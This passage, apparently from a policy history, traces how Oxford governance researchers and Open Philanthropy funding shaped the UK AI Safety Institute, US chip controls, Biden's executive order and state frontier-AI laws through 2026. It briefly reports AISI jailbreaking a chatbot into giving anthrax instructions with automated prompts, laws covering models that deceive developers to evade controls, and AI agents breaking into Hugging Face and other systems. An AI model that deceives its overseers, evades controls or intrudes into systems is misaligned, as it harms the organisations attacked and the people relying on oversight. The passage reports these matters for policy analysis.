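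| None stated | Nitarshan Rajkumar | The department's first frontier AI researcher | Doctoral research |
| None stated | Ollie Ilott | Director of the taskforce | Sunak's private office |
| None stated | Yarin Gal | Research director | Machine learning at Oxford University |
| None stated | David Krueger | Helped to plan the research; left by February 2024 | Machine learning at Cambridge |
| None stated | Rumman Chowdhury | Research director; left that role by February 2024 | Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI |
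| None stated | Geoffrey Irving | Research director from February 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| None stated | Chris Summerfield | Research director from February 2024 | Neuroscience at Oxford University |
| None stated | Other researchers | Technical team | DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research, Center for AI Safety, Center for Human-Compatible AI |

Gal and Summerfield worked at Oxford University, but in machine learning and neuroscience, so counting them would make this a claim about the university as a whole rather than about GovAI. Most of the people named came from technical research, business or the civil service.

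Hogarth announced Leung's arrival on 30 October, two days before the summit, in the taskforce's second progress report (2023). He wrote that she had led OpenAI's work on governing advanced AI, with a particular focus on frontier regulation, and recommended her doctoral thesis. By then the government had already settled the taskforce's budget, chair and name, as well as the plan for a permanent institute. From inside the government she could influence only later decisions, though she could have influenced these earlier ones from outside as a lead author of the July paper.

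The taskforce also had 11 partner organisations by then, including RAND, the testing group ARC Evals and the security firm Trail of Bits. GovAI was not one of them, but it had indirect links to two. Jason Matheny of RAND had worked at FHI, and the Collective Intelligence Project lent the taskforce Divya Siddarth, who had co-written the July paper.

### What GovAI contributed

GovAI reported giving British policymakers "extensive advice" in 2023. It wrote several memos and seconded people to the science department to help carry out its plans. This was a larger commitment than the few months Anderljung and Schuett spent in the Cabinet Office in 2022. GovAI lists seven pieces of formal policy advice for 2023 and early 2024. Six went to American bodies, and the seventh, with Jess Whittlestone as first author, responded to a British review of computing. The memos are not on the list, so it is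 hard for outsiders to compare them with what ministers did.

Some of the advice was public. When the summit was already planned, Ben Garfinkel and Lennart Heim wrote a post for GovAI called "What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?" On the same site, Nikhil Mulani and Whittlestone proposed an information-sharing regime for foundation models in Britain, similar to the reporting measure in the 2023 agenda. GovAI also spoke at the summit.

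After the summit, GovAI and the think tank Demos invited government leaders, companies and civil society groups to discuss Britain's AI strategy on 10 January 2024. In her briefing, Seger wrote that Britain needed concrete policies of its own to keep pace with the United States and the EU. She noted that a House of Commons committee had asked for a tightly focused AI bill in August 2023, and that the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, had included only a minor reference to AI.

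### Donors, companies and Sunak's advisers

In September 2023, Politico reported on links between Sunak's AI advisers and donors from the effective altruism movement. Other outlets then investigated the advisers' financial ties and found money from companies as well.

Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) looked at Yoshua Bengio, who sat on the taskforce's advisory board, and his former student Krueger. Krueger had helped obtain a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder, for Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio directs. Mila had also received a total of $10 million from Google in three sums since 2016. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a briefing by the campaign group The Citizens, focused on Matt Clifford. His company had raised £130 million the year before from investors including DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

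Hogarth had said in his first report that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. His advisory board also included the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), two other national security officials and a family doctor, none of whom seems to be a donor's protégé. But a conflicts policy would do little about the shared outlook that a few donors can encourage in a field.

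Other sources of advice were disappearing at the same time. The AI Council, a committee of independent experts, met for the last time on 21 June 2023. That autumn The Record, in *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, reported that the government had also dismissed eight experts who had once been due to scrutinise how public bodies used algorithms. The dismissal is better evidence than the grants that attention was moving from present uses of AI to future models, because it was the government's own decision. It still doesn't show that donors caused the change. The company heads had told Sunak in person that existential risk should be taken seriously, and he did not propose the licensing law that campaigners for strict regulation would have wanted.

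### Bletchley and the new institute

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Some Conservatives opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement would mean much less without it. China attended and signed the declaration, along with the United States, the EU and other governments. On the first day, the taskforce's researchers gave ten-minute demonstrations of the risks of misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

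The nine companies agreed there to work with governments on testing models before and after release. The governments also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chaired and Ben Clifford of GovAI later managed. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, thought Sunak's gamble had succeeded, although voters were unlikely to notice (Gill, *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*).

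Sunak had announced AISI a week earlier, in a speech objecting to companies "marking their own homework". He also refused to "rush to regulate" and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. In February 2024, Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that AISI had started testing models before release. The tests covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, effects on society, models' ability to act on their own or deceive people, and the strength of companies' safeguards. Most of these overlap with the dangers in the July paper.

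Leung became AISI's chief technology officer. In August 2025 Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister who had replaced Sunak, also made her his AI adviser, a move the government announced in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*. She took over from Matt Clifford and split her time between Downing Street and AISI, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025). Leung had worked at GovAI from 2017 to 2020, according to BusinessCloud, and GovAI's staff page *Jade Leung* still listed her as an affiliate in May 2026. She is the clearest case of an Oxford governance researcher with a senior post in the British government, though she became the prime minister's adviser almost two years after the Bletchley summit.

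### What AISI does now

The government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in 2025. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government wanted to match the new Trump administration's language, and say that AISI's basic objectives did not change.

In May 2026 the New York Times reported on the institute in an article that The Indian Express carried as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institute had about 100 staff and £360 million of government money, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. In one test, four experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them instructions. The same team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. AISI had found serious gaps in every leading model it tested, and it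 shared its results with the companies so they could fix them.

That record is better evidence of AISI's usefulness than praise from Jack Clark, who said it moved "as quickly as a tech startup". Clark's company, Anthropic, is one of those AISI tests. Companies outside the United States had no say in who received Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. AISI was the only non-American government body to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings within a week of the model's announcement.

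But AISI evaluates models by agreement with the companies that develop them. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) describes its arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Anthropic had already decided not to release Mythos to the public when AISI published its results. If a company had decided to release a model despite a bad result, AISI would have had no frontier AI law to stop it.

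### Why there was no frontier law

A prime minister can set up a testing team fairly quickly, with money and the companies' consent, but a law takes parliamentary time and may annoy the companies whose cooperation the testers need. In February 2024 the Conservatives accepted that all countries would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems, but they kept the existing approach for the time being.

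Labour went further in its manifesto for the election that July, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government repeated the aim in its first King's Speech, but no bill had followed by mid-2025, when the account by Ritchie and colleagues ends. They suggest that ministers feared losing investment, especially from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that Britain had to approach such companies with humility and "statecraft" because they spent more on innovation than the British state did.

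Labour had also promised the fastest sustained growth in the G7, but its own rules limited borrowing and it had pledged not to raise taxes on working people. AI looked like one of the few remaining ways to improve public services cheaply. In January 2025 Starmer accepted almost all of the 50 recommendations in an AI plan that Matt Clifford had written, and promised to "test AI long before we regulate".

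Britain's size makes the problem worse, because a company that dislikes European rules still wants European customers but might give up the smaller British market. Ritchie and colleagues answered that a law could mostly require what companies already do or have promised to do, which would give them little reason to leave. They proposed a flexible regulator and duties on safety, security against theft, and transparency. A law that mainly repeats existing practice would reassure investors but change less, at least until a company tried to abandon that practice.

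Investment is a plausible explanation, though Ritchie and colleagues offer it only as a possibility and cite no minister who admitted it. Sunak's reason, that nobody understood the technology well enough, has weakened as AISI has learned more. Officials know that every model they tested has serious gaps, so they can at least write a duty to look for them.

### Promises in late 2026

By autumn 2026, Andy Burnham was prime minister and AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems. Breese (2026) reported on 8 October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

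Four days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release systems they could not adequately control, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026)). The government was considering changes to a cyber security bill already before the House of Lords, and ways to identify and report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, saw "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that any duty to report incidents might fall only on their victims, such as hospitals and utilities (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Under such a rule, a hospital attacked by an AI agent would have to report it, but the agent's developer might not.

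Burnham went further in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement 10 Downing Street posted on 1 December. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He wanted the G20, the group of large economies that Britain would lead in 2027, to agree that people should be able to detect and correct AI that goes wrong, that developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should check their work, and that dangerous tools should be kept out of the wrong hands. Disclosure and independent checks were part of the 2023 agenda. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, so their cooperation remained voluntary, as it had been at Bletchley.

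## 2019 to 2025: people and ideas in Washington

Jason Matheny, who asked the Senate for AI licences in April 2023, had been a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2009 and 2010, years before GovAI existed. He worked there on existential risk, according to *Jason Matheny*, the Effective Altruism Forum's page for his 2016 talk. By then he was director of IARPA, which funds high-risk research for the American intelligence services. FHI advised IARPA on existential risk, and Matheny visited Oxford as IARPA's director to discuss AI safety, biosecurity and policy.

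Matheny later founded a think tank, worked in the White House and, in July 2022, became head of RAND. The *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) in the congressional record mentions Oxford University but not FHI. The omission is reasonable because his post at FHI was short and long ago, but much of the case for Oxford's influence in Washington depends on him.

### Open Philanthropy's bet on CSET

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with Matheny as director. GovAI's grants in 2018 had totaled $526,000. Georgetown announced in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown* that CSET would give nonpartisan advice on AI and national security.

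Open Philanthropy argued in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that progress in AI would bring more demands for government action. Nobody could yet foresee the details, so it was worth making sure that officials had good advice. Open Philanthropy agreed with Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, that national-security officials focus too much on technological superiority. Having the best AI does not prevent accidents, and a race to build it could cause them.

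The funder warned that "heavy government involvement in, and especially regulation of, AI could be premature", and that CSET might encourage such regulation just by drawing attention to the subject, but it trusted CSET to be careful. These reservations are evidence against the idea that a donor set up CSET to get AI companies licensed. Matheny did ask for licences four years later, after GPT-4 had come out and he had left CSET.

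Open Philanthropy also said it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He joined the White House in March 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million for CSET.

### Who worked there and who went into government

Three other members of CSET's early staff had worked with GovAI. Helen Toner had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy, then lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI as a GovAI research affiliate. Carrick Flynn was GovAI's founding assistant director, according to his CSET biography, and his Brookings page lists him at GovAI and CSET at the same time. Remco Zwetsloot's CSET page describes him as a GovAI affiliate and doctoral scholar who had also worked at OpenAI.

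CSET also employed three people who later held important technology posts under President Biden. Tarun Chhabra moved from CSET to the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, according to Indiaspora's *Tarun Chhabra*. Ben Buchanan also joined the council and later became the White House's special adviser on AI, according to the host of CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Saif Khan worked on chips and AI at the council before advising the commerce secretary, according to IFP's *Saif Khan*.

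| Person | Tie to FHI or GovAI | Post at CSET | Post under Biden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | FHI research associate | Founding director | White House, 2021 to 2022 |
| Helen Toner | GovAI affiliate | Director of strategy | None listed |
| Carrick Flynn | GovAI's founding assistant director | Research fellow | None listed |
| Remco Zwetsloot | GovAI affiliate and doctoral scholar | Research fellow | None listed |
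| Tarun Chhabra | None listed | Senior fellow | National Security Council |
| Ben Buchanan | None listed | Senior fellow | National Security Council, then special adviser on AI |
| Saif Khan | None listed | Research fellow | National Security Council, then Commerce Department |

Matheny is the only person in the table with both an Oxford tie and a post under Biden. CSET supplied people to the government, but most of them did not come from Oxford.

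CSET was also linked to the July 2023 paper through Kevin Wolf, one of two lawyers who co-wrote it, who had run export administration at the Commerce Department. In his testimony *Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the US-China Playing Field*, Wolf (2024) listed CSET as a second affiliation alongside his law firm.

### Counting graduates and tracing chips

Dafoe's 2018 agenda had listed talent and computing power among the inputs to AI progress, and CSET had the money to collect data on both. CSET's founding team included a data-science director who had worked at the Department of Homeland Security and a former CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology. GovAI, with seven researchers in 2019, had nothing comparable.

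Zwetsloot worked mainly on talent. He and his colleagues surveyed recent graduates of leading American doctoral programmes in AI, estimated how many Chinese students were studying in the United States, and compared the number of science doctorates in China and the United States. They found that more than 80% of international students who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed there for at least five years. This finding supported the case for welcoming foreign researchers, and Zwetsloot also argued publicly against a ban on Chinese science students.

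Khan worked on chips, and CSET's page *Saif Khan* lists a brief that covers each part of the chip supply chain and shows where the United States and its allies are strong. This helps show where a government could intervene. An army that wants AI chips can buy them from abroad or have them made at home. Blocking sales of finished chips stops the imports but gives the buyer a strong reason to build factories. Blocking sales of chipmaking machines makes those factories much harder to build.

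Flynn thought it was in democratic countries' interest for China to keep relying on them for the most advanced chips. He favoured narrow controls that would deny the Chinese government tools for repression while preserving trade. He also examined which controls on AI technology would work, which would not and which might do harm. CSET researcher Khan likewise wanted targeted controls with few side effects.

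This work offered officials a reason to care about computing power even if they dismissed forecasts about dangerous models. CSET found that the Chinese military relied on American technology and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea for its AI chips.

### The chip controls of October 2022

The Biden administration announced its export controls on 7 October 2022. They stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, and also covered chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* called them a landmark in US-China relations. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* explains that the rules reach some goods made abroad. For example, a chip from a Taiwanese factory can fall under American law if its production involves certain American technology.

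Former CSET staff had a large part in this. Alan Estevez took charge of export controls at the Commerce Department in spring 2022. According to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, Matheny and Chhabra told him over breakfast that they were planning something big and would need his help. Several former officials told WIRED that Chhabra's determination was central to getting the policy through. Estevez recalled that the White House wanted to restrict more items than Commerce did. Matheny left for RAND about three months before the announcement.

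The Washington Examiner obtained documents showing that Matheny had hired Buchanan into the White House under a law that lets universities lend staff to the government. Its article, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), also quotes Semafor's description of Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions.

The article raised a possible conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had supplied almost all of CSET's money, and Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Anthropic later supported the export controls. But Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed Georgetown each month, so the donor was not paying for his government work. Anthropic's letter urging the government to keep the controls came in 2025, more than two years after they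 began. Buchanan said that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

The evidence about CSET's papers is weaker than the evidence about its people. In an article that CSET quotes, its director, Dewey Murdick, credited its analysts with helping to change how officials saw the chip industry. He was writing about the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American factories, and he was describing his own organisation. None of these accounts traces a clause of the October rule to a CSET paper. Khan and Flynn had favoured joint controls by several countries, but the United States acted alone in October.

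The policy also partly conflicts with the reasons for founding CSET. Open Philanthropy had worried that single-mindedly pursuing technological superiority would make accidents more likely, and the controls were meant to preserve that superiority. In FHI's 2013 race model, a wider lead can make the leader more careful, which would be an argument for the controls. But danger in the model also rises as rivals become more hostile, and cutting a country off from advanced chips is unlikely to improve relations.

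The controls were a form of compute governance, but they included none of the five measures in the 2023 agenda. An American company could still train any model it liked without testing it or telling anyone.

### RAND and its new money

RAND is much older than CSET and has long done research for the American government. After Matheny arrived in July 2022, Open Philanthropy began to make large gifts that he could spend at his discretion. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, he divided the October 2023 gift among several projects, including a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China.

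Open Philanthropy said in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* that Matheny's record at IARPA, CSET and the White House had impressed it. Its *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* describes another gift, to a RAND centre working on these subjects. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records a further gift, made after Biden left office.

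| Date | Recipient | Open Philanthropy's grant or gift |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million |
| April 2023 | RAND | About $5.5 million |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million |
| 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6 million |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million |

The April 2023 figure is inferred from the $16 million total for that year that Senator Ted Cruz gave in a letter to Matheny. By these numbers, CSET received about $102 million and RAND about $27 million. The same funder was also GovAI's largest, so similar advice from all three would not be independent confirmation.

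Lennart Heim, GovAI's specialist in computing power, became a more direct link when he moved to RAND. But he was still publishing from GovAI in 2023, so his move cannot explain RAND's contribution to that year's executive order.

### Who drafted section 4

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped write Biden's executive order on AI, particularly section 4, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. Matheny had spoken of RAND's help days before Biden signed the order.

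A RAND spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. According to Cruz's summary in his letter (Senate Commerce Committee (2024)), Politico had reported that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher, and some of his colleagues supplied "substantial" written drafts. The difference matters because an official who receives a recommendation still has to decide how to turn it into law, while a draft may already settle who has to report, what they must report and where the threshold lies. Outsiders cannot tell how much of RAND's wording survived without seeing its drafts.

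DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes another reply, from RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday, who said that RAND exists to research important topics and share that research. That is true, and a White House with few AI specialists would naturally ask for help. But it is still a concern that a small group of donors paid for much of the research.

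Cruz, the senior Republican on the committee, thought the order showed RAND's influence because it contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to Congress on 19 September 2023. Alstott testified only six weeks before the order, and if he was already helping with the drafts, he may have recommended measures he knew were in them.

Matheny's own testimony is better evidence because it came earlier. The order closely resembled an earlier RAND proposal. It relied on the Defense Production Act, as he had proposed in April, and used the threshold he had suggested in June. The July paper also mentioned 10^26, so the number could have reached the White House by more than one route.

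RAND's report on protecting model weights from theft is easier to rule out as a source. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote it, told VentureBeat for *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* that his team had not known about the order. He pointed out that the White House's voluntary commitments had included the order's security provisions months before the report came out. He also thought Politico's coverage had a "conspiratorial tone". He said that people who had worked on AI safety for a long time had probably met effective altruists, because few others were interested until recently.

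Some of the criticism was careless. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, though its money came mainly from Moskovitz and his wife. In September 2024 he also described Matheny as a member of the trust that chooses part of Anthropic's board, but VentureBeat had reported that Matheny's term would end on 31 December 2023. That still means he was a member while RAND was helping with an order that would impose duties on Anthropic, which is a more serious concern than most of those in Cruz's letter. Members of the trust had a responsibility towards Anthropic, though no financial stake in it.

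The order gave NIST, the federal standards agency, the job of working out how to test models. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) describes a letter in which worried members of the House science committee questioned how research from groups such as RAND might affect that work.

The connection between Oxford and section 4 is indirect. Matheny's post at FHI had ended thirteen years earlier, and he had since run an intelligence agency and worked in the White House. His time at Oxford may well have shaped his interest in catastrophic risk, but that does not make RAND's drafts the Oxford group's work.

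### Horizon's fellows

Zwetsloot left CSET and co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022, according to The Org's page *Remco Zwetsloot*. Horizon places fellows with technical knowledge in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen of these fellows.

Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was leading the chamber's work on AI, and his three main allies each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. One of those allies was Mike Rounds, who had asked Matheny about the pause letter that April. A fourth fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, whose committee had recently announced plans for licensing. Other fellows worked at the departments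 of defence, state and homeland security.

Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* reported that Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, shared the worry that licensing would strengthen existing monopolies.

Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said its founders had first run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. He denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Defenders could add that the arrangement was legal and that congressional offices need technical staff. Lazzaro called the influence covert, but by 2024 Horizon's website had a page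 introducing its fellows.

Reporters found that donors paid for people who worked close to AI legislation. They did not identify any clause that a fellow wrote or any senator who changed position on a fellow's advice. A fellow can still affect a bill in less visible ways, for example by choosing which experts a senator meets.

### After January 2025

President Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of returning to office. The venture capitalist David Sacks became his adviser on AI and helped lead work on a new plan (Fortune, 2025). Most of Biden's senior AI staff went to universities and think tanks, and some joined AI companies, according to Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*. Khan, for example, became a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

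The institutions continued after their access in Washington ended. CSET's funding was due to last through 2025, and Open Philanthropy made another gift to RAND in May of that year. The government's testing institute also survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In January 2026, Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, though the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, still considered it underfunded (Fortune (2026)).

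The chip controls survived too, but President Trump became willing to bargain over them. In 2025 his administration withdrew a later rule, issued in Biden's last days in office, that had extended limits to much of the world. In August, Trump said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would probably come to see him about selling China a weaker version of a new chip. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), a former official who had served under both presidents said that "export controls aren't in vogue". Members of both parties in Congress nevertheless backed a bill to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Bloomberg used a CSET explainer in its coverage, according to CSET's *Export Controls*.

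## Which parts became rules, from October 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023, fifteen days after the July paper, the White House announced that seven AI companies had promised to test new models before release with help from outside experts, share information about risks with governments, protect unreleased models from theft, and publish what their models could and could not do. The promises had no legal force. President Biden's order turned some of them into legal duties that October, and the European Union and three American states have since passed laws of their own. These laws cover reporting, safety standards and testing, mostly for models above a compute threshold, but none of them introduced licensing.

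| Measure | Reports to government | Safety framework | Testing | Licence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments, July 2023 | Promised | No | Promised | No | Voluntary |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Required | No | Results reported | No | Repealed January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Required | Through a voluntary code | Required | No | In force; Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
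| California SB 1047 | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | No | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Required | Required | Summaries published | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Required | Required | Summaries published | No | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required | Required | Outside audits of compliance | No | Takes effect January 2027; annual audits from 2028 |
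| White House accord, September 2026 | None announced | Internal controls | Outside auditor | No | Voluntary |

### What companies must report

Executive Order 14110 applied to companies that were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. The companies had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red teaming. Because the order covered planned training, officials could learn of a model before it existed. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes the order as the main US framework for regulating frontier AI. President Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office.

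American states then brought back part of the reporting duty. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

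New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature passed the Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. She signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

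Large developers in New York must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This addresses Anderljung and colleagues' concern about models that companies use but never release. They had also warned that spies would want a regulator's files. New York limits access to these summaries and exempts them from public records requests.

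The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines reportable incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or injury. If a thief copied a model and waited a year to use it, the developer would have nothing to report in the meantime. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

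The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but as far as is known they injured no one and did no catastrophic damage. A similar attack in 2027 would probably be reportable only if it fitted this category, and the company would first have to judge whether it did.

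New York's list of catastrophic dangers also differs from the July paper's four examples. It includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models evading the control of their developer or user. It leaves out tailored disinformation, and it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who directs a model step by step falls outside this part of the definition.

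### Safety frameworks that companies write themselves

A frontier AI framework is a company's own document on how it manages catastrophic risk. In New York, it must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. The company must follow the framework, review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

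When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. New York does not require specific tests or set a pass mark. Companies can be penalised for ignoring their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague ones, since a company that promises little is less likely to break its promises. Publication gives them a reason to promise more, because journalists and rival companies can see who promised less.

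Experts in GovAI's 2025 survey generally agreed that several parties should set thresholds for advanced AI, but in New York each developer sets its own. GovAI's researchers also studied company policies that allow weaker safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model, according to GovAI's report for 2025. New York's rule on amendments does not prevent a company from adopting such a policy, provided it publishes the change and its reasons.

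The New York legislature stated in its findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, though some did not disclose enough. As Anderljung and colleagues had expected, company practice became law, so the legal requirements are in effect based on the companies' own frameworks.

California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and would have required a safety plan, the ability to shut a model down and annual outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous.

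Newsom then appointed a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 adopts key elements of that report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53. The legislature partly conceded this in findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), where it said that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might become dangerous and require another law.

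### Testing as a legal duty

The EU AI Act goes further by making testing itself compulsory. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The law presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

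A Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the act's details. Markus Anderljung helped draft it as a vice-chair. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. Under the safety chapter, signatories write a framework, test their models against it and report to the AI Office. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must still obey the act and show by other means that it does.

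The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. New York can seek at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

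Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other state laws but adds independent audits of whether a company complies, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported. GovAI had published a similar framework in 2025 for outside reviews of whether companies keep to their safety commitments. An audit of this kind can establish whether the company ran the tests it promised, but it may reveal little about whether they were the right tests.

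California lawmakers have proposed independent bodies to certify AI developers (SB 813) and a state register of AI auditors (AB 1405). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that includes outside auditors, internal controls and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and the Associated Press reported that the president described it as an agreement to "self-police".

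### Registration without approval

In their 2023 summary for GovAI, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the right regime "may even include licensing requirements". Of the three states, New York has come closest to requiring a license. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs.

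The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but contains no evidence about safety, and the section has no step at which an official approves or refuses it. The requirement is therefore registration rather than licensing. Anderljung and colleagues had paired registration with reporting in the July paper. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus whatever it owes towards the regulator's costs. A year of daily penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the requirement covers.

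The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. On 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

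The Commission's power to withdraw a model is more like a licence in its effect, but the company doesn't need permission to release the model. The Commission can act only after the release, which is too late if people have already downloaded the weights.

### Whether Congress will keep the state laws

No comprehensive federal law had replaced Biden's order by 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on the arguments over who should regulate AI. The federal government had put more effort into trying to stop states from regulating AI than into passing such a law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

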